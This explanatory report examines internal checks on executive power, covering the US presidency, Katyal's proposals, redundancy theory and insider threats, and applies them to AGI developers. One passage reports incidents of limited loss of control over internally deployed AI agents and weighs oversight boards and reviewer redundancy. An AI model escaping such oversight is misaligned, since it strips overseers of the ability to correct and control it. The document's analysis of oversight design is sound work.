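# Internal Separation of Powers in Government Agencies and in AGI Developers

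## What it means to check power from inside a hierarchy

Internal separation of powers means dividing authority among offices within one executive hierarchy so that they restrain each other and the person at the top. Neal Katyal's *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) applied the phrase to the American presidency. The arrangement is older than the paper and also exists in companies, hospitals and armies.

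In this report, the head is the person at the top of a hierarchy, such as a president or a chief executive. An internal check is an office, person or procedure inside the hierarchy that can expose, delay or stop the head's decisions. An outside enforcer is a body the head does not command, such as a court or a legislature, that can enforce an internal check.

### Checks between branches and checks inside one

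Ordinary separation of powers works between institutions that do not answer to each other. In the United States, Congress makes the laws, the President carries them out and the courts decide disputes about them. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison explained how this design could work without relying on officials' good character. Each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on the others for their pay. The people in each branch also need legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator, for example, has such a motive because defending the Senate's powers also protects his own importance.

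Judges were a difficult case because they need special qualifications, and the method of choosing them must put those first. Madison's answer was permanent tenure, which he expected would soon destroy judges' sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

A checker inside a hierarchy has little independence because they work for the person whose decisions they are supposed to check. That person typically appoints the checker, sets their pay and budget, decides on their promotion, and can overrule their advice or abolish the post.

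Both sides can cite Madison. In the 1788 essay, he observed that people also divide subordinate offices, in private as well as public affairs, so that each may check the other. A year later, in the First Congress, he argued that the President must have the power to dismiss executive officers, because only then would a "chain of dependence" run from the lowest officers up to the President, and from the President to the community. The Supreme Court relied on that second argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Offices can check each other while all answering to one person, so the two positions are compatible until an office has to resist that person.

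### The American executive in outline

The President heads the executive branch. Below the President are departments such as State, Defense and Justice, whose heads the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Department heads are the most senior political appointees. Such appointees generally arrive and leave with the President who chose them. A president can make roughly 4,000 of these appointments, according to *Quick exits*, an analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce. More than 1,300 of them need Senate confirmation, according to the group's *Political Appointee Tracker*. The others include White House aides, senior managers just below the top appointees, and holders of confidential or policy posts, from junior assistants to chiefs of staff. On July 31, 2026, 2,928 people held these senior management and confidential or policy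 posts, the most under any administration in at least 40 years.

Nearly everyone else is a career official, a government employee hired on merit who stays when administrations change. The Center Square, a news service, reported that 22 major agencies employed 2.01 million civilians in January 2026, down from 2.27 million in December 2024. There are still around 500 employees for every political post. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from the audit office that works for Congress, traces the fall to nearly 378,000 departures against about 127,000 hires. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, from the government's personnel agency, shows a net loss of 258,108 employees across the whole government between January 20, 2025 and September 2026.

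Most career officials can appeal against dismissal to an independent body, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. Political appointees ordinarily cannot. But according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a June 2026 order made about 8,000 senior career posts at-will, which means an agency can dismiss the holders without showing cause.

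Independent commissions sit at the edge of the hierarchy. Congress put several members at the top of each and meant them to have some independence from the President. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices business conduct, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The statute let the President dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a rule lawyers call for-cause protection. The Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), concludes that the President can now likely dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection.

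### AGI developers

An AGI developer is an organisation building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Definitions vary. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and some definitions are based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits. METR's *AGI*, a short primer by a group that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build it.

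An ordinary company faces plenty of outside restraint because customers can leave, competitors can catch up and regulators can inspect it. The comparison with a presidency becomes serious when one developer gets far enough ahead that these restraints weaken.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how much power the developer of the first AGI could gain. Whoever builds it has to decide which rules it will follow, and the obvious default is to give the project's own governing body the final say. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce systems well beyond human ability, that body could hold an overwhelming advantage over everyone else, including governments. In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them.

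This scenario is speculative, and the note is explicitly a work in progress. The scenario requires AI progress to be very fast, sustained, and mostly inside one project. Forethought also thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a de facto government, because the government of its country has far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can take it over.

A more immediate concern is that developers already run their most capable systems inside the company first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes tens of thousands of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) working inside these companies at any given time, for far more total hours than the human staff. It also traces 2026's first real incidents of limited loss of control over AI to this internal use. Governments and the public lack basic visibility into internal use, according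 to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), whereas problems with a released product become public and often push the company to fix them. Employees are therefore best placed to spot a bad decision early, but they work for the head who made it.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but the charter doesn't name anyone inside the company who could hold its leader to that promise.

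### The five conditions

The five conditions set out here are this reference's own summary of what an internal check needs. Other writers would divide the matter differently.

A checker needs to know about a decision in time to stop it. A pharmacist who reviews the week's prescriptions on Friday can find out who got a wrong dose but can no longer prevent it. With AI, the time available can be very short. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about control over frontier AI, warns that a wrong decision at machine speed can repeat a million times before anyone notices. The checker also has to know enough to understand what they are checking. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk when an AI system can call on other AI systems, alter the code they depend on and start new training runs.

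The second condition is that the checking office has a view of its own, because knowledge is of little use to one that sees everything as the head does. When a house buyer hires the surveyor recommended by the seller's agent, the surveyor may be competent and have full access to the house, but he would like the agent to recommend him again. An office can also lose its own view by drawing all its information from the team it reviews, or all its staff from the head's former colleagues.

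The third condition is security against dismissal, which here also covers other penalties a head can impose on a subordinate, such as a pay cut, a transfer to a distant office or a job with no duties. A teacher with a permanent contract can fail the principal's son with less risk than a substitute whose contract is renewed weekly. Madison thought that if judges were not independent in their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

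Even a secure and well-informed checker achieves little if the head can ignore their objections. An objection must affect what happens. If a sports club's rules require two signatures on every cheque, the treasurer can block a payment by refusing to sign. A treasurer who has only a right to give advice can make the chair uncomfortable but cannot stop the payment. Useful arrangements between advice and a veto include a compulsory delay or a duty on the head to answer in writing.

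The last condition is that an outside institution backs the check. The club's two-signature rule works because the bank returns a cheque that has only one signature. If the bank paid the cheque anyway, the treasurer's refusal to sign would not protect the club's money. In government, a court or legislature usually plays the bank's role.

Each of these conditions is necessary for a check that must hold against a determined head, and this means that their probabilities multiply. Suppose each condition holds with probability 0.8, and suppose they hold or fail independently of one another. The probability that all five hold is then

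0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about 33%. An office that looks fairly sound on every point would fail about two times in three. The figures are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any real office. Other values show how the total responds:

| Probability that each condition holds | Probability that all five hold |
|---|---|
| 0.8 for each | 33% |
| 0.9 for each | 59% |
| 0.95 for each | 77% |
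| 0.8 for four conditions, 0.2 for the fifth | 8% |
| 1 for four conditions, 0.2 for the fifth | 20% |

A check can be no more reliable than its weakest condition. For the whole check to work 80% of the time, each condition would have to hold about 96% of the time. A head who wants to defeat the check needs to break only one condition and can pick the easiest, for example by leaving the checker off the invitation list or by waiting for her to retire and appointing a friend.

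The calculation is oversimplified in two ways. First, the conditions are matters of degree. An auditor who cannot stop a payment, for example, may still deter a bad one by recording it. Second, the conditions are not really independent. In the extreme case where all five hold or fail together, they all hold 80% of the time instead of 33%. But the failures are unlikely to be spread randomly across decisions, because a head who is planning something improper has reason to keep the checker uninformed, replace her and rewrite the rules, perhaps all in the same month.

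### Three aims

People who recommend internal checks want different things from them, and the five conditions matter to different degrees depending on the aim.

One aim is to prevent abuse by a head who knows a decision is wrong, or does not care, and treats the check as an obstacle. Security against dismissal and backing from outside matter most here, because those are what the head will attack. But the same security also lets officials resist lawful orders, and President Trump has defended the new at-will category by arguing that job protections let a "deep state" resist his agenda. The Supreme Court made a related point in *Trump v. Slaughter*, quoting Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If several offices can each block a decision, voters have trouble working out whom to blame.

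When the aim is to prevent honest error, the people doing the checking mostly need timely information and an independent view, because the head would want to know about the mistake. Protection against dismissal still helps, since employees often hold back bad news even from a boss who would welcome it, but it doesn't have to withstand a determined effort to get around it.

The third aim, improving decisions, applies even when nobody is about to do anything wrong. Katyal argued that decisions are better when the State and Defense Departments have to convince each other. For this to work, offices need different outlooks and a reason to talk, but they hardly need a veto.

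A check's success at one aim, such as catching mistakes, is weak evidence that it would succeed at another, such as stopping abuse by a superior. A pharmacist who catches a doctor's slip shows that she reads prescriptions carefully, but she might not refuse a doctor who owns the pharmacy and is selling opioids on the side.

Plans for AI can have the same gap. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a board that could decide, possibly by supermajority vote, whether a single large project may start using a newly trained model internally. To keep the board from gathering too much power, the proposal would limit it as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI outside its authority. Such a board could catch a dangerous model that the project's head sincerely believed was safe, but it would have no say if the head meant to misuse a safe one.

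## The argument for internal separation of powers

In *Internal Separation of Powers*, Katyal (2006) presented checks inside the executive branch as a second-best option. He thought that Congress was the best check on a president but had stopped doing the job. He was not neutral, since he was lead counsel for the Guantánamo Bay detainee who successfully challenged President George W. Bush's military commissions in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*.

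### Why Congress stopped checking the President

Within a week of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised the use of military force. Two months later it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened intelligence and police powers. Congress did little after that. It passed no law on the detention of American citizens or on the new military commissions, and it stayed silent when the President accepted thinly argued readings of the Geneva Conventions. Katyal was willing to assume that the President had the legal power to do all this, but he objected that one person had made such large decisions alone.

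He attributed the silence mainly to incentives. Since the 1930s, the courts have let Congress hand broad powers to the executive branch. Congress could once cancel particular executive decisions without the President's signature, through the legislative veto, but the Supreme Court struck this down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress must now pass a bill, which the President can veto, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives can protect a presidential decision.

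Katyal described the result as a ratchet and a lock. A president reads a vague statute as giving him a new power, the courts defer to his reading, and the threat of a veto keeps Congress from correcting it. Legislators who expect a veto have little reason to try, especially if they belong to the president's party. The filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill, doesn't stop him either, because a president who relies on an old statute needs no new bill.

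A Congress too passive to regulate detention seems unlikely to redesign the executive branch. Katyal replied that broad structural changes can be easier to pass than specific policies, because interest groups struggle to work out who will lose. He cited the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which made the most sweeping changes to the executive branch in half a century. But the act also weakened job protection for about 170,000 federal workers, a change Katyal deplored. The example shows that Congress can reorganise the executive, but it gives no reason to expect stronger internal checks.

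### The mechanisms

Katyal wanted a general statute to make binding a set of practices that administrations had followed informally and inconsistently. It would have these parts:

- Two or more departments share responsibility for a subject, so that they argue about it before it reaches the President and he hears more than one account.
- Career officials get stronger protection and better prospects of promotion, on the model of the Foreign Service, the American diplomatic corps.
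- Departments with relevant expertise must have a chance to comment before the President acts, if there is time.
- The executive must report certain decisions to Congress with reasons, for example a decision that a treaty on the conduct of war doesn't apply to a particular conflict.
- A neutral Director of Adjudication settles legal disputes between agencies, a task that belongs to Justice Department lawyers who also advise the President.

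He also suggested that when one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, the minority party could hold its own oversight hearings and appoint two ombudsmen to each agency to hear from whistleblowers.

The parts depend on one another. In 2001 the State and Defense Departments already had overlapping responsibilities, and Katyal conceded that this had failed to restrain the President. The White House hid the final details of the military commissions plan from the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. Of the five conditions, Powell's department met the one of having its own view but not the one of knowing in time. A duty to consult would address that gap.

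Reports to Congress would give internal checks outside support. President Bush decided in February 2002 that the Geneva Conventions did not protect certain detainees, and the public learned his reasons only two years later, through a leak. By then, as Katyal pointed out, reversing the policy would have looked like weakness.

### Why the President keeps the last word

Katyal deliberately designed this scheme so that a president who insisted could still overrule everyone. He accepted much of the unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. He thought the Constitution might well require an override. He also valued speed in a crisis and wanted elected leaders to be able to correct an expert who was mistaken or had lost sight of the consequences for foreign policy.

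Katyal argued that even a weak check can discourage abuse. As a precedent, he cited Justice Department regulations on special prosecutors, which he had helped draft. A special prosecutor investigates without day-to-day supervision. The Attorney General can veto the prosecutor's proposals but must then notify Congress, so an Attorney General who tries to bury an investigation risks congressional hearings. Katyal hoped that similar reports on presidential overrides would create "deterrent costs" and, over time, a habit of compliance.

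A small calculation, which is not his, shows how this is meant to work and where it is weak. Suppose a president overrules an internal objection only if he gains more than he expects to lose. His expected loss is the probability that Congress finds out, multiplied by the damage he suffers if it does:

- With no duty to report, the probability is 0.1 and the damage is 100 units, so he expects to lose 10.
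- With a duty to report, the probability rises to 0.9, so he expects to lose 90.
- If his own party runs Congress and goes easy on him, the damage falls to 10 units, so he expects to lose 9.

In the last case, the reporting rule works perfectly, but the deterrent is no stronger than before. This is a serious problem for a theory that starts from the failure of Congress. Katyal admitted that a Congress under one-party control might not act even on abundant information. He answered that elections every two years would give the reports some effect, and that minority hearings would give the losing party a voice. The internal checks still depend on outside bodies, a dependence that Gillian Metzger, another law professor, has examined separately.

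### Three rivals inside an agency

Jon Michaels's *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers* examines power inside individual agencies, whereas Katyal focused on how departments compete to influence the President. In Michaels's account, later reformers found the Constitution's three-branch system too slow for a modern economy, so they created agencies that could write rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them. This recombined much of the power that the framers had divided.

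Lawyers alarmed by the new agencies of the 1930s and 1940s then worked through Congress and the courts to build a second set of checks. Michaels identifies three rivals: the political appointees who run an agency, its career officials, and the members of the public who take part in its work. Suppose an agency head wants to drop a limit on a pollutant to please a political ally. Career scientists can record that the evidence doesn't support the change. Local residents can object during the public comment period and may later sue. The agency thus reproduces the constitutional pattern of three bodies with different interests, none of which can easily act alone.

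Katyal wanted new legislation because he thought the internal checks had weakened, and he concentrated on foreign affairs, where secrecy keeps the public out. Michaels thinks lawyers built the system long ago and later generations must maintain it, and he treats the public as an essential part of it. The two also give the constitutional branches different roles. Katyal's internal checks make up for an absent Congress, while Michaels (2016), in *Of Constitutional Custodians and Regulatory Rivals*, called judges, presidents and legislators "custodians" who should keep the rivalry inside agencies healthy. This is awkward for the President, who appoints one of the rivals and is also supposed to protect the other two from it.

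The rivals may also stop competing, even if all three groups still exist on paper. Michaels worried most about privatisation, in which contractors take over work such as drafting rules and running prisons. Agency heads gain private partners who help with their agenda instead of opposing it, and career officials lose their influence.

### Energy and accountability

Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court Justice, worked in President Clinton's White House before writing *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001), the best-known defence of presidential control. She argued that such control makes the bureaucracy more open and responsive to the public, and brings both energy and competence to regulation. In her view, agencies left to themselves tend towards inertia, and only a president can make coherent changes across many of them at once. She also thought presidential control improves accountability,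 because voters know whom to blame. She accepted that her conclusion would be less sound if the political system failed to limit the President's use of this power, but she expected his accountability to the public to help prevent that failure.

Katyal answered that Kagan was writing about domestic policy when the President's opponents controlled Congress. Accountability to voters does little when decisions are secret, or when they mostly affect people who cannot vote, such as foreign detainees. He added that a president who will soon leave office may gain from a convenient reading of the Geneva Conventions, while the danger to captured American soldiers comes later. Career officials will still be at work then, so they have more reason to raise the danger.

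Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) extended the argument to domestic agencies. It argued that White House reviewers think about costs and benefits and the President thinks about his agenda, so only the agency has an institutional commitment to the statute it administers. After Donald Trump's first term, the article concluded that Kagan had been right about the benefits of presidential control and wrong about the risks, but it did not recommend abandoning presidential control altogether.

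### Friction

A check that slows bad decisions can also slow good ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how reliably it separates the two and how much harm a bad decision does.

Suppose a department receives 100 proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 are bad. A careful review stops half of the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones, so it prevents 5 mistakes and loses 9 improvements. The review is worthwhile only if the average bad proposal would do more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average good one would do good. A clumsy review that stopped half of all proposals would prevent the same 5 mistakes but lose 45 improvements, so the average harm would have to be more than 9 times the average good.

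This helps explain why Katyal chose the war on terror as his case study, since an error there can mean years of wrongful detention. He agreed that internal checks could worsen gridlock when different parties hold Congress and the presidency. That was another reason for the presidential override, which lets a president with a good case overrule objections and defend the decision in public. In emergencies, Katyal would let the president act first and have other agencies examine the decision afterwards.

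### Unelected officials

National Review's *The Strange Idea That a Cabinet Officer Should Report to the President* (2023) gives a different, conservative account of the problem, contending that unelected officials have become the main force in making national policy and can frustrate policies they personally dislike. It cites David Bernhardt, a former cabinet officer, who was most concerned about well-meaning employees who push a pet cause when they should be neutral administrators. The article also blames political appointees, who often leave hard decisions to career staff to avoid criticism.

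Katyal quoted a similar complaint from Laurence Silberman, a former ambassador and judge, who wanted the State Department to stop giving senior posts to career diplomats. Katyal replied that entrenched officials also take a long view, and that the President can always overrule them. This reply works better against open disagreement than against quiet delay, because a president can't easily overrule officials who never send him the draft he asked for.

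*The Accountable Bureaucrat*, by the law professors Bernstein and Rodríguez, provides some evidence on how often career officials obstruct their superiors. Between July 2016 and May 2018, they held long, open-ended interviews with 39 current and former officials from 11 agencies about how agencies turn statutes into policy. They sorted the transcripts by topic and looked for common patterns. They didn't ask about accountability, so interviewees had less reason to present themselves as accountable.

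Some interviewees did describe obstruction. One said that colleagues who called a change "not possible" often meant that they had never done it that way and didn't want to. Others had seen staff slow work near the end of a president's term. But according to Bernstein and Rodríguez, nobody described obstruction as normal or even frequent. More often, career staff worked out the options and appointees chose among them, and an appointee with a new idea needed an ally among the career staff to get it through.

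### How agencies reach decisions

The people interviewed for *The Diffuse Executive* (Bernstein and Rodríguez 2023) rarely knew what the President wanted on a specific question, and often assumed that he had no view. One said that the President knew nothing about the science of coal dust in mines and would leave it to the experts. Appointees worked out his general priorities from campaign speeches and the testimony of senior officials. A draft rule circulated repeatedly among policy staff, lawyers, budget officials and other agencies, a process one interviewee compared to a spider web. Bernstein and Rodríguez contrast these findings with the picture of a president whose orders pass down through the ranks.

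The main exception was the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The White House kept a multi-year schedule of planned rules and called officials in to answer questions about very small details of a draft. Even then, it mostly managed the timetable and tested the agency's reasons. Bernstein and Rodríguez infer that controlling many areas this closely would take immense amounts of staff and attention.

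The study supports the claim that many people inside an agency can question a decision before it becomes final. It fits less well with the idea that appointees and career officials are rivals, since they mostly described each other as necessary partners.

The interviews are also weak evidence about a head who intends to abuse power. Bernstein and Rodríguez found interviewees largely through acquaintances and do not claim a representative sample. Most of the appointees had served under Obama and only one under Trump, and the researchers expect cooperation to weaken when appointees attack the programmes they run. Power may also look diffuse because a president ignores most decisions, but the White House took control of the health insurance rules and the military commissions, which it cared about.

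### What the argument assumes about people

Katyal's theory assumes that a person's job shapes what they notice and want, so that Colin Powell would act differently as Secretary of State than he had as the country's top military officer. Katyal declined to blame John Yoo, the government lawyer who argued that the Geneva Conventions did not cover certain detainees, because the structure around Yoo made such positions predictable. If Katyal is right, better structures should produce better advice from much the same people, without requiring them to be unusually virtuous.

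The theory needs career officials to care about something besides the head's approval, such as their agency's reputation, the law it administers or their own standing in ten years. They must also be able to act on it without harming their careers. Katyal noted that the best employees think more about their next job than about keeping their present one, so protection from dismissal achieves little if political appointees control promotion. A career official may gain nothing by resisting a president, unlike the senator in Madison's theory, who gains importance.

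The check also depends on the President wanting to avoid exposure. A leader whose supporters enjoy his fights with officials may even welcome the publicity that Katyal counted on to deter him. The President can also replace the people on whom the check depends. Katyal recognised that the more power a post carries, the more tempting it is to give it to a loyalist. His remedy was to make sure that Congress learned what that person decided and why.

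## Rival and duplicated offices

Katyal wanted the State and Defense Departments to have overlapping responsibilities. This is a form of redundancy, giving the same task to more than one office so that one can catch what another misses. Experts in public administration traditionally considered it wasteful. Since the late 1960s, a small group of political scientists and economists has argued that redundancy can also make government more reliable.

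### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau made an influential early argument for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they have so much spare capacity. He thought organisations needed it too, because managers often plan as if they understand a problem when they do not. He warned that if an organisation had only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). For example, a ministry with only one office for estimating the cost of warships has no second estimate to check against the first, and may not discover a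 mistake until it has to pay.

Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on public transport in a 1980 report, *Redundancy in Public Transit*, and a 1985 book, *Parallel Systems*. The report covers the San Francisco Bay Area, where one agency ran buses and another ran rapid rail. Two long strikes hit the buses, and the railway had mechanical faults and labour disputes. The two together were still more reliable than either alone, because the agencies were almost completely independent and trouble at one did not spread to the other. The region's overlapping routes helped again after the 1989 earthquake. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*, drivers who could not use the Bay Bridge could take other bridges, and many commuters switched to the underwater rail tube beside it, which had plenty of unused capacity.

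Bendor also studied Washington, D.C., where a single agency ran both buses and trains. It was more reliable than he had expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. Careful design can therefore partly substitute for duplication. But Washington's managers gave too little attention to the old and ailing bus system.

These cases are encouraging, but transport is an easy test because passengers notice immediately when the buses stop, and they can take the train instead. When a reviewer overlooks a bad decision, it may be years before anyone notices.

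US government agencies already overlap a great deal. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), Doran cites GAO's count of 82 programmes to ensure teacher quality and notes that more than a dozen agencies share responsibility for food safety. He attributes much of this overlap to congressional committees, which protect their jurisdiction by creating programmes and preserving old ones. If he is right, much of the overlap arose by accident, and nobody chose the agencies so that they would make different mistakes.

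### Rivals and duplicates

Duplicate offices have the same mission, like two laboratories that test the same blood sample. Rival offices have different missions but deal with the same decision, like a finance department and a safety department that both review a plan for a cheaper bridge. The appointees, career officials and members of the public in Michaels's account are rivals in this sense.

Duplicated offices are good at catching accidental errors. If one laboratory mislabels a sample, the other probably won't mislabel the same one. Duplication is less useful against a mistaken belief that both laboratories share, such as trust in a faulty test.

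Rival offices are more likely than duplicated ones to notice a shared mistake, because they start from different assumptions and have different goals. They also have less reason to leave the work to each other. A safety department, for example, knows that the finance department will not look for cracks. But rivals may object just to protect their own territory, so the head of the organization has to work out which warnings are sincere.

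### What extra reviewers add

If three reviewers each miss 10% of bad decisions, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same bad decision 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints a passage in which Bendor does the same calculation for a car with three separate brake circuits.

In practice, reviewers often read the same summary or have the same training, and three copies of one AI model would share nearly everything. A common-cause failure is a fault that makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three. They then miss 2% of bad decisions together, and each misses another 8% separately, so the share that gets past all three is

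0.02 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2.05%. This is much better than one reviewer but about 20 times worse than three independent ones. Hiring seven more reviewers with the same weakness would barely help, because all ten would still miss the same 2%. Giving one of the original three a separate source of information could help far more.

Reviewers may also relax because they know others are checking. If each one's miss rate rises to 50%, the three together miss 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The three together match one careful reviewer when each misses about 46%.

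Review also blocks some good decisions. If each of the three reviewers wrongly blocks 5% of them and any one reviewer has a veto, together they block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The last row of this table shows that a different voting rule changes the result considerably. The table assumes that relaxed reviewers wrongly block good decisions as often as careful ones do.

| Arrangement | Bad decisions missed | Good decisions blocked |
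|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Three independent reviewers, each with a veto | 0.1% | 14% |
| Three with a veto each, a fifth of misses sharing a cause | 2.05% | 14% |
| Three relaxed reviewers, each with a veto | 12.5% | 14% |
| Three independent reviewers, two of whom must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |

In the earlier example, a department receives 90 good proposals and 10 bad ones. If it replaces one reviewer with three independent reviewers who can each veto a proposal, it blocks about one more bad proposal and about eight more good ones. The change is worthwhile only if the average bad proposal does more than about 8.4 times as much harm as the average good one does good.

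Requiring two objections gives better results on both counts than using a single reviewer. But when only one reviewer understands the problem, the other two can outvote that reviewer.

### When each office leaves the work to the other

In the table, relaxed reviewers were assumed to miss half of all bad decisions. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), the political scientist Michael Ting used game theory to study why offices might choose to relax. Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. In Ting's model, a political superior decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies may want a different policy than she does, and they choose their own policy or how hard to work.

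Ting found that adding agencies can help a superior whose aims differ from theirs. It helps less if even one agency's aims are close to hers, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each would rather leave the effort to another. The superior may not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first.

A simple example, not taken from Ting, shows how the problem arises. An office gains 10 units if anyone catches a bad decision. A careful review has a 90% chance of catching one and takes effort equivalent to 4.5 units. An office working alone expects to gain 9 units from the review, which is more than the effort it takes, so it does the review and misses only 10% of bad decisions.

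Suppose there are two identical offices. If one is sure that the other will check, its own review raises the chance of catching a bad decision only from 90% to 99%. That gain is worth 0.9 units and the review costs 4.5, so the office doesn't check. If neither knows what the other will do, there is a stable outcome in which each checks about 56% of the time. Each office then misses half of all bad decisions, and 25% get past both. With three offices, the same reasoning gives a combined miss rate of about 35%.

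The head can bring the rate back to 10% by making one office clearly responsible, but then the others add nothing. To benefit from all of them, she has to give each a reason to do its own work, for example by recording what each one found and rewarding it for catching errors that the others missed.

Ting's model is about a superior who wants to control her agencies, whereas an internal check is meant to restrain the superior. Duplication can even help her escape a check. If either of two legal offices can approve a plan, she can take it to the more compliant one.

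### More guards and less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American nuclear sites quickly added guards, and experts urged Congress to support more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Unlike most spare parts in a machine, the people in his argument know about each other.

One danger is that an added component can bring down all the others. Sagan explained this with jet engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine also had an unrealistically high 10% chance of failing on a flight, the chance of losing the plane would be:

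- 10% with one engine
- 8.2% with two engines, either of which can keep the plane flying
- 11.5% with three engines, any of which can keep the plane flying.

According to Sagan, Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777.

In the reviewer example, shared mistakes limited how much extra reviewers could help, but they never made three reviewers worse than one. A component that can damage the others is more dangerous, because each one added creates a new way for everything to fail. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes these two types of related failure and argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

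At a nuclear site, the equivalent of an engine fire is a guard who helps the attackers. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the 1984 killing of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. She had received death threats after a military operation against Sikh separatists, and officials, preparing for an attack from outside, posted extra guards at her home. One of the new guards and a long-serving guard conspired to kill her. The long-serving guard might have killed her alone, so the case does not prove that adding guards caused her death. But the guide also cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

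People may also do less when they think others will do the work. Donald Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, applied this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspected that the mistake survived partly because there were so many reviewers. That is a guess, and even diligent reviewers could have missed the mistake if they all relied on the same faulty drawing.

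Sagan also thought that a backup encourages people to take more risks. His main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company responsible for the rocket boosters, worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it. The cold affected both seals. Other explanations for the decision to launch include pressure to keep to the schedule and an engineering culture that had come to accept growing risks, which could be true alongside Sagan's.

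### How strong is the warning?

Matthew Bunn, who later wrote about insider threats with Sagan, thought the argument showed a real problem but gave no reason to stop adding guards. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards give the best result, about 84%, and six are useless. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) makes a small change to the illustration, with each additional guard multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. Total effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there as many more guards are added.

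Bunn noted that no published data showed which assumption was right. He also listed reasons why more guards might improve security. Guards may be more likely to stay and fight if they expect to win. A single traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but might hardly matter in a force of 20. A larger force can also enforce a two-person rule, under which nobody handles critical material alone.

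A two-person rule can fail when a single cause compromises both people. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, got the managers to open the vault, and took £26 million.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three dangers on a computer. Infiltration made security fall as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The result depends partly on an assumption, found in an earlier version of the paper, that the capacity to vet and supervise guards stays constant as their number rises. The simulation therefore supports a narrower warning against adding staff faster than an organisation can supervise them.

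### Overlap in American intelligence

American intelligence agencies have long had overlapping responsibilities, and reformers disagree about whether they need more unity or more competition. According to Lederman's *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, the agencies could not work as an integrated whole before the 2001 attacks because their structure dated from the Cold War and nobody was in charge. The commission that investigated the attacks recommended a Director of National Intelligence with enough authority to make the agencies work together. *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) analyses this fragmentation and the choices involved in structuring and overseeing the agencies. Integration helps analysts combine facts that different agencies hold, but it can also leave a government with fewer separate judgements about what the facts mean.

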